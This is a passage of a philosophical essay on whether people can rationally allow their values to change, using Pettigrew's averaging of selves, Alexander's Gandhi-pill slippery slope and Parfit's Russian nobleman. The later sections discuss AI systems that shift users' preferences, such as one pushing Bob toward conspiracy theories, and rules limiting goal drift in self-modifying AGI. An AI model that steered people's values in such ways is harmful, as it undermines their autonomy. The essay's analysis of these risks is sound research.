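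Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply. They agree that it is usually irrational to deprive oneself of the means to achieve one's goal later, but they make an exception when the means is having the goal itself. They argue that if Marian abandons her goal, she doesn't fail to achieve a goal she still has, because it is no longer hers. The critic answers that means-irrationality is failing to take the necessary means, whether or not one ever fails to achieve a goal one still has.

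The critic seems right about Marian if she simply wants the wall to be blue. But people want some things only on the condition that they will go on wanting them. A man who plans to have pancakes tomorrow may not mind if he wakes up wanting eggs. The objection from timing is much stronger for desires like his.

This affects how much weight the woman with ten free hours should give to her reading. If she values it only as long as she likes it, she can lose interest in books without losing anything she now cares about, so she needn't count those seven lost hours as a reason against the passion. But she probably wants her elderly father to have visitors whether or not she will still care, so if the passion would make her stop visiting him, her present values give her a strong reason to refuse it.

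Southan and colleagues don't predict that rational agents *will* abandon their goals. In the online discussion, Southan grants that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and so is usually rational. If their argument is right, the woman could rationally refuse the passion, but accepting it wouldn't be a failure of means-rationality either.

### Averaging earlier and later selves

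Pettigrew would give the later self's values some weight from the start. He struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he cared about. In the Cardiff University post, he says he came to see himself as "a corporate entity", a collection of selves with different values, and his decision as something like a group decision.

In Pettigrew's rule, a *state* is one way things might go, including what the person values at each time. For each state, she takes the utility that each of her past, present and future selves in that state gives to what happens there, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, and they may differ from state to state. She then chooses the option with the highest expected total, using only her present beliefs about how likely each state is. Pettigrew thinks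 that sensible present beliefs already take account of what she knows about her beliefs at other times, but that nothing similar is true of utilities.

His main example is Aneri, who is choosing between police work and a job in conservation. She now gives police work 3 points and conservation 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will give police work 10. If her past selves don't count and her later self has weight *w*, police work scores 3 + 7*w*. Conservation scores 5, because her values stay the same if she takes that job. As a police officer she would give conservation only 1, but that score doesn't count here because she would hold those values only if she joined the police. She should therefore join the police if *w* is more than 2/7.

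The passion for running has the same form. The woman's present self gives it 19 and her later self gives it 50, so it scores

(1 − *w*) × 19 + *w* × 50 = 19 + 31*w*

If she only loses the discomfort, her values stay the same, and the average is 33 whatever *w* is. The passion has the higher average when 31*w* is greater than 14, which means *w* is more than about 0.45. She judges like a realistic agent if *w* is 0 and like a hedonistic one if *w* is 1.

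Pettigrew counts only the selves who exist in a given state, and this affects the result. The passionate runner would give 36 points to three hours of running and seven of reading, but if the woman never becomes passionate, that runner doesn't exist and her score isn't counted. If it were counted anyway, the quieter life would score 33 + 3*w*, and becoming passionate would score higher only if *w* were more than 0.5.

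The result can also depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Pettigrew imagines adopting a girl named Sophie, who might turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. Each of his selves gives 2 points to adopting her and 1 point to not adopting her. But his later selves value these two ways she might turn out very differently, and if he averages the utilities for each separately, with equal weights, adopting her scores 0. He proposes describing outcomes finely enough to include everything any of his selves will ever care about. If the passionate runner would care whether she ran on trails or roads, the woman has to take that into account now.

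### Choosing the weight

Pettigrew thinks rationality puts few limits on the weights, though some are more reasonable than others. He recommends giving more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, for instance by sharing more of its memories and values. The woman's later delight in a passion would therefore count for less the more the passion changed her, which makes large changes harder to justify than small ones.

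But *w* is the combined weight of all her later selves, and there may be many of them. If she gives her present self and nine later selves equal weight, *w* is 0.9 and the passion scores 46.9. To keep *w* below 0.45, she would have to give her present self more weight than the nine later selves combined.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that giving more weight to closer selves is sometimes a mistake. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando wants to commit part of his pension to charity but knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. If he gives more weight to closer selves, he should commit the money to charity. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits, although it seems reasonable for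 her to give more weight to her later, better values. Pettigrew's rule permits her to do this but doesn't require it.

Giving the later self all the weight would be a mistake for a different reason. In a paper on nudges (attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them), Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's worry that if a nudge changes someone's values, she may approve of it afterward only because it changed them. Similarly, if *w* were 1, a pill that made the woman love counting bricks, at 6 points an hour, would beat both reading and running.

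### Putting both selves on one scale

The formula 19 + 31*w* also depends on both selves using the same scale. Doubling all the numbers in a utility function, or subtracting 20 from each, leaves it representing the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. But doubling only the passionate runner's numbers raises her score for her life from 50 to 100, and the passion then wins when *w* is more than about 0.17. Subtracting 20 instead lowers her score from 50 to 30, and the passion never wins.

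In many group decisions, subtracting a constant from one member's numbers makes no difference, because it lowers every option equally. Here it matters, because the passionate runner exists in only one of the states. Pettigrew therefore needs to fix the zero of the scale as well as the size of a point.

A simple method is to give each self's worst outcome 0 and her best outcome 1. If the only outcomes are the ways of dividing ten comfortable hours, running for all ten is the worst outcome for the present self and the best for the passionate one. The passion scores *w*, while losing the discomfort scores 1, so the passion could at most tie. Pettigrew rejects this method because it makes the value a person gives something depend on what else she can imagine. For example, each time a man imagined a worse torture, his score for lemon ice cream would have to rise.

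Pettigrew prefers to ask people to compare differences in how much they value things. The woman might judge that her regard for ten hours of running had grown by about as much as she used to value ten hours of reading over having no free time. Two such comparisons are enough to put both selves on the same scale. He thinks it is reasonable to expect people to make them, since a later self often remembers what it was like to be the earlier one. But the woman has to decide before she becomes passionate, when she knows only one side of the comparison.

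### Not knowing what the later self will value

L. A. Paul's doubts about taking up a later self's point of view apply to these numbers too. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that certain experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and may change what they care about. If a passion for running is like this, the woman can't know in advance how much she will value it, so she isn't justified in using the figure of 50.

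Pettigrew replies that she can treat the number as one more thing she is uncertain about. Suppose she thinks her later self is equally likely to give the passion 50, 40 or 30 points. The average is 40, so the passion's expected score is 19 + 21*w*, and it wins only if *w* is more than 2/3. She can base these chances on what people who love running say about it.

Paul objects that relying on such statistics alienates a person from her own decision, because her future is then "determined by Big Data or Big Morality" and not by her own deliberation. Pettigrew thinks this confuses two ways of relying on other people. The woman consults other runners because their experience is evidence about what her own later values will be, whereas someone who adopts the majority's moral views because she can't make up her mind isn't finding out what she herself values.

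The philosopher Sarah Moss raises a different objection. She argues that in important decisions a person should rely only on probabilities she *knows*. The woman may have read that most committed runners are happy with how they spend their time. But she may also be over forty, have a bad knee and love books, and she can't rule out that committed runners like her are much less happy. Pettigrew points out that this problem isn't limited to life-changing experiences. A doctor who knows that a treatment cured 98 percent of patients in a trial also can't rule out that her patient belongs to a group with worse results.

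Paul suggests that people facing these choices should ask whether they want to *discover* what the new life is like. Wanting to find out might be a good reason for the woman to try running, but it is a weaker reason to become passionate about it, since she would give up seven hours of reading a week for a discovery she could make only once.

Paul and Moss both accept relying on ordinary statistics when little is at stake, as when someone who has tried neither Vegemite nor Marmite chooses one for her toast. The stakes of running for three hours a week are probably closer to those of that choice than to those of becoming a parent. A passion that took up all of a person's free time would be harder to treat as a low-stakes choice.

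## Whether steps that are each rational can add up to drift

Few people would agree to let running take over their free time if they had to decide all at once. It usually happens gradually, as a person runs a little more each year and each year decides how much to run by slightly different values.

Katsafanas says that his running was rational at every instant, although what made it rational changed. This claim is about his reasons for each run at the time. It doesn't follow that when he detested running, he would have approved of coming to love it. Katsafanas would have, since he was trying to become someone who loved it, but someone else could have good reasons for every run and still become a person he would once have been ashamed of.

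Suppose a man runs one big race a year, and each race makes the next one worth 3 points more to him. As he gets keener, he enters races that clash with increasingly important family occasions.

| Year | Value of the race | What he misses | Value of what he misses | Gain by that year's values | Gain by first-year values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | A Sunday dinner | 1 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | 6 | His father's birthday | 4 | +2 | −1 |
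| 3 | 9 | A weekend with his parents | 7 | +2 | −4 |
| 4 | 12 | His sister's wedding | 10 | +2 | −7 |

These occasions matter as much to him in the fourth year as in the first, but every year the race is worth 2 points more to him than what he misses. Even if he looks a year ahead, he finds no reason to stop. In the first year he gains 2 points by skipping the dinner and expects to lose 1, by his present values, when he skips the birthday, for a net gain of 1. The net gain is the same in the second and third years. But by the values he started with, he loses 10 points over the four years.

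A man can approve of who he will be next year, and next year he can approve of who he will be the year after, even if today he doesn't approve of who he will be in two years. Similarly, each paint sample in a row can look the same as its neighbor even though the samples at the two ends are plainly different colors.

### Gandhi and the pills

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2012) gives a starker example in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will turn him into a murderer. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die, which is ordinary goal preservation. He is then offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1 percent less reluctant to kill. A Gandhi with 99 percent of his pacifism is still very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity, so he accepts,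 and then he gets the same offer again.

The original Gandhi might be willing to go down to 95 percent and no further. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill cares slightly less about pacifism and would be content with 90 percent. Alexander supposes that every Gandhi would accept becoming 5 percent more murderous, but no more. Gandhi then keeps taking pills until he is rampaging through Delhi, "killing everything in sight", although he approved of every pill when he swallowed it.

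He could avoid this by refusing the first pill. But that seems wasteful, since he would be turning down a million dollars over a difference people might never notice.

Alexander thinks real slippery slopes work this way when changing a rule also changes people's opinions about how the rules should change. He compares them to an evening of playing a computer game. He plans to stop at midnight, but at midnight he wants ten more minutes, and at 12:10 he wants another ten, and so on until sunrise. At every point he cares far more about the next ten minutes than about anything later, so his values haven't really changed, though he will be sorry in the morning.

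If the racing man wakes up the day after his sister's wedding wishing he had gone, he gave in to temptation, but if he is pleased with his race time, his values have drifted.

### What foresight and a fixed stopping point can do

How far Gandhi slides depends partly on how much he foresees. Suppose he starts with 100 points of reluctance and each pill removes one. Each version of him will accept a fall of up to five points for the money, but no more, and can predict what later versions will do.

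A Gandhi with 5 points left will take five more pills, since he can accept ending up at 0. A Gandhi with 6 points won't take even one, because he knows that at 5 he would go on to 0, and a fall of six points is too much for him. By the same reasoning, a Gandhi with 7 to 11 points will take pills until he reaches 6, and a Gandhi with 12 will refuse. The stopping points are the multiples of six, so the original Gandhi takes four pills and stops at 96.

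This result is fragile. If the Gandhi at 96 wrongly believes he could take one more pill and then stop, he will go on. The reasoning also has to start from a last pill, and people who run a little more each year have no last step to start from. Still, modest foresight can help. If, in his first year, the racing man had looked two years ahead, he would have seen that the first three races would leave him 3 points worse off overall by the values he had that year.

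Alexander's solution is a fence at a *Schelling point*, which he describes as an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he didn't trust himself, he could leave the things he treasured most with a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth. He would then get five million dollars, a million more than he got through foresight alone, and he wouldn't have to predict exactly what every later Gandhi would do.

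The fence works better in an obvious place. Midnight is a good time to stop playing a game, but someone who is still playing at 12:01 and sets a new limit of 12:10 will find it easy to set another one later. The racing man could resolve never to miss a family birthday, or anything more important, for a race. If he can find a race each year that makes him miss only a Sunday dinner, he gains 8 points over four years, judged by his first-year values, instead of losing 10. A rule against missing anything that "really matters" would be weaker, because his later self would decide what counts.

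A later self also has to respect the fence, and the Gandhi at 95 would like to build a new one at 90. He would presumably still keep his oath, because the pills affect only his reluctance to kill, and the threat to his possessions works because he still wants them. If a change affected everything he cared about, he would have no reason left to respect the fence.

A fence of this kind therefore has to do something harder than Holton's resolutions, which protect people from desires they expect to pass. It has to restrain someone who has sincerely changed his mind and may be right.

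### The nobleman who did not trust his later self

The philosopher Derek Parfit described someone in this position in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In *Parfit and the Russians* (1989), Beck quotes the case and criticizes Parfit's interpretation of it.

A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as only "his corrupted later self". In middle age he asks her to revoke the document, and she refuses.

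Parfit thinks the wife is right. On his theory, a chain of psychological connections, such as memories, makes someone the same person over time, and these connections can be stronger or weaker. When they are weak enough, we can sensibly speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife made her promise to the earlier self, and only he could release her from it. Since he no longer exists, her promise is like one made to somebody who has died.

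Beck replies that if the two selves are that separate, the young man had no right to give away the middle-aged man's inheritance. Parfit holds that one person's promise can't bind someone else. The wife has probably changed a lot in twenty years too, so she may be a different self from the one who promised. And if the husband has kept many of his memories and traits, he should also keep some of his right to release her. Beck adds that marriage depends on a promise, so by Parfit's reasoning she may now be the young man's widow.

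The first of these objections is the most serious, and it applies to anyone who wants to guard against drift. The more a later self differs from an earlier one, the more reason the earlier self has to restrain the later one, but the weaker its right to do so. If the nobleman is the same person throughout, he may restrict his own later choices, but the later change of mind is also his own.

It is easy to side with the wife, perhaps because giving land to peasants seems generous. Suppose instead that a young miser, afraid of becoming generous, signed a document to keep the peasants from ever getting the land. As with Burri's Fernanda, who expected her values to improve, few people would want the earlier self's wishes to be followed.

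### What each view can check

On Katsafanas's view, a person checks each step by what she cares about when she takes it, which can include where the steps are leading. In his first year, the racing man could count the wedding he would someday miss as a reason against training. But if he drifts over hundreds of training runs, each run adds only a small fraction of a point to the eventual loss, and the appeal of training on a fine evening easily outweighs that. A few years later, he no longer holds the values that would have led him to object.

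Callard's aspirant has a direction, because she measures her progress against someone who fully appreciates what she is learning to value. This suggests that Gandhi could ask before each pill whether he admires the man it will make him. He doesn't, since he is taking the pills for the money. The racing man probably never admired people who miss weddings for races either. But the question helps less when someone admires the wrong people. A new member of a cult may sincerely admire its leaders, and she can't yet tell whether they have anything to teach her.

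If Wolfson is right that people often begin with a partial grasp of a thing's value, experience can test their desire as it grows. Someone who finds less value in each concert will tend to want fewer concerts. Gandhi's pills bypass this test, because nothing happens to him between pills that could show him anything good about killing. The racing man passes it easily, since he finds more value in running every year.

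His case is difficult for both Callard and Wolfson. Running may be as good as he has come to think, and he may see its value more accurately than he did at first. The problem is that it pushed other things aside. Callard and Wolfson mostly discuss whether someone's growing desire fits its object, so their accounts give him little reason to monitor his other values.

Katsafanas's account has an advantage here, because a person's balance of reasons includes everything he cares about. The runner would probably learn more by reviewing that balance once a year with his sister, who remembers what he used to say about family, than by paying closer attention to running.

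### Which changes are legitimate

Refusing to change at all would prevent drift, but Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one* that people can't live that way, because nobody starts with a complete picture of the world. People meet situations they have never considered, and forming an attitude toward something truly new means changing their values.

Ammann distinguishes three kinds of change in values. A woman replaces a value when she comes to think that animals matter morally and becomes a vegetarian. A man who prizes courage develops a new value when he comes to prize compassion as well. Someone who thought honesty only meant not saying false things refines an old value when they come to think it also rules out other kinds of deception.

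Refinement can lead to very different values, even though it sounds the safest. Ammann imagines a child who finds all violence atrocious. The child might become a pacifist, or might conclude that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep violence down. Either adult could have reached that view by reasonable steps, and each might think the other had betrayed what the child believed. So there may be no definite answer to whether the child would have approved of a given adult's values.

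Ammann's overview, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, says AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges legitimacy by how a change comes about, whatever the resulting values are. Roughly, a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and the more able they remain to slow, stop or reverse it. A new love of jazz passes this test if someone develops it by going to concerts out of curiosity, but not if a cult manipulates them into it.

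Gandhi seems to pass, which is a problem for the test. He takes every pill freely and remains able to stop after any of them, though he loses the wish to.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI chatbots, relies more on reflection. It counts a change of view as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's perspective, takes it in thoughtfully and feels that the new view is authentically her own. Gandhi does not meet these criteria because he never reflects on whether killing is acceptable. But a thorough enough change would also make the new view feel authentic.

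The same criteria distinguish regretting an action from regretting a value. The racing man might regret missing the wedding, or regret having become someone who would miss it. If he regrets neither, this may only mean that he has drifted further.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers AI systems that learn from people's moral judgments, which may shift over time. If someone's later judgments reflect better-formed preferences, the system could give them more weight. If the judgments only vary at random, the system should use methods that tolerate noise. Its designers have to know why the judgments changed before they can choose between these approaches.

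The numbers in a model may not settle the matter either. Suppose we relabel the table so that it describes a new father. Evenings with his daughter replace the races, and the family occasions he gives up become an hour of overtime, a client dinner, a conference and finally a promotion. By his first-year values he still loses 10 points, but most people would say he had grown up. Carroll and colleagues similarly observe that an influence in their own models that seemed objectionable can seem desirable when they tell a different story about the same mathematics.

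### Limits on how far values may move

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences an AI system should serve when it can change them. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and he loses 100 points when he sees the first one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so he gains 100 points from each one after that. If the system adds up his satisfaction as it goes along, the total is positive by the third theory.

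A system that serves Bob's first preferences will leave him alone. But if it had started when he was already a conspiracy theorist, it would have tried to keep him that way. And a system that serves his final preferences can change him in any way, as long as he likes the result.

One of their own proposals would let the system do only what every self the person could become would find at least as good as its doing nothing. A similar rule for self-change would work well for Gandhi. The original Gandhi prefers five pills and five million dollars to no pills, and so do the more murderous Gandhis, who mind the pills less. The original Gandhi would object to a sixth pill, so the rule sets the limit where he wanted his fence. But Bob's two selves disagree so completely that the rule prevents the system from doing anything. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen in many settings.

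Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that doing nothing always satisfies this rule, so following it would often mean doing nothing in practice. They would let AI systems influence people within limits. At each moment, they measure the gap between a person's preferences and what those preferences would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. They set one limit on the gap at every moment and another on the sum of the gaps over the whole period.

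Kanwal and Tran describe the first limit as one on the speed of change, but as written it restricts how far a person can ever get from the baseline, so a limit of five points would stop Gandhi after his fifth pill. Oddly, he would eventually exceed the second limit, however high it was set, even if he stopped changing after five pills. By then his gaps add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 points, and the total grows by another 5 for every further period he stays at 95.

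They also require that the person at the end not be too dissatisfied with how things went. A murderous Gandhi might easily meet this condition, so the other limits are still necessary. Another condition is that factual errors affecting the person's preferences should not grow. This could help the racing man, who may have persuaded himself that his sister didn't mind. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for people already on a harmful path, as in addiction.

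In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) proposes rules for AI systems that rewrite themselves. *Moderated goal evolution* limits how fast a system's goals may change. This slows drift but does not prevent it. If Gandhi could lose at most one point a month, he could still reach 0 in a little over eight years. Goertzel accepts that goals may eventually change radically, because he wants such systems to be able to outgrow their earlier forms.

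Under his stricter rule, *goal stability*, each change has to be smaller than the last by at least a fixed proportion. Suppose Gandhi's first pill removes 1 point, and each later pill removes at most four-fifths as much as the one before. Then his total loss can never exceed

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 points

however many pills he takes. Goertzel expects random disturbances to keep real changes from shrinking all the way to nothing, so the limit would not be this neat in practice.

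He only sketches his proofs, and he lists several ways the argument could fail. A system might put too little effort into following the rule, or a rare event might change its goals a great deal at once. Its measure of distance might also leave out something important. The racing man could make this last mistake if he tracked only how fast his love of running was growing and not what he was giving up for it.

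### Planning to become wiser

A limit on how far a person's values may move is awkward for someone who thinks her present values are poor. Callard's music student, for example, wants her values to end up far from where they are now. She would like to trust a later self who understands more, but she can't check each of that self's judgments, because doing so would take the understanding she doesn't yet have.

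Researchers who study AI systems that build more capable successors face a similar problem, which they call *Vingean reflection*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. A system can't predict everything a smarter successor would do, because if it could, it would already be as smart. Yet it needs some assurance that the successor will act on the right values.

Chess suggests part of an answer. An amateur playing the world champion can't predict his moves, but she can predict that she will lose, because she knows he is trying to win and is very good at it. Similarly, the music student might trust her later self without knowing what she will hear in a symphony, as long as she expects to keep trying to hear what is good in it.

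But the rules of chess define what counts as winning, and the champion can't change them by getting better. The student's idea of good listening will change as she learns, so to tell whether she is improving, she needs something that isn't changing in the same way, such as her teacher's judgment. The nobleman relied on his wife for the same reason, and she could keep the land for the peasants only because her ideals had not faded with his.
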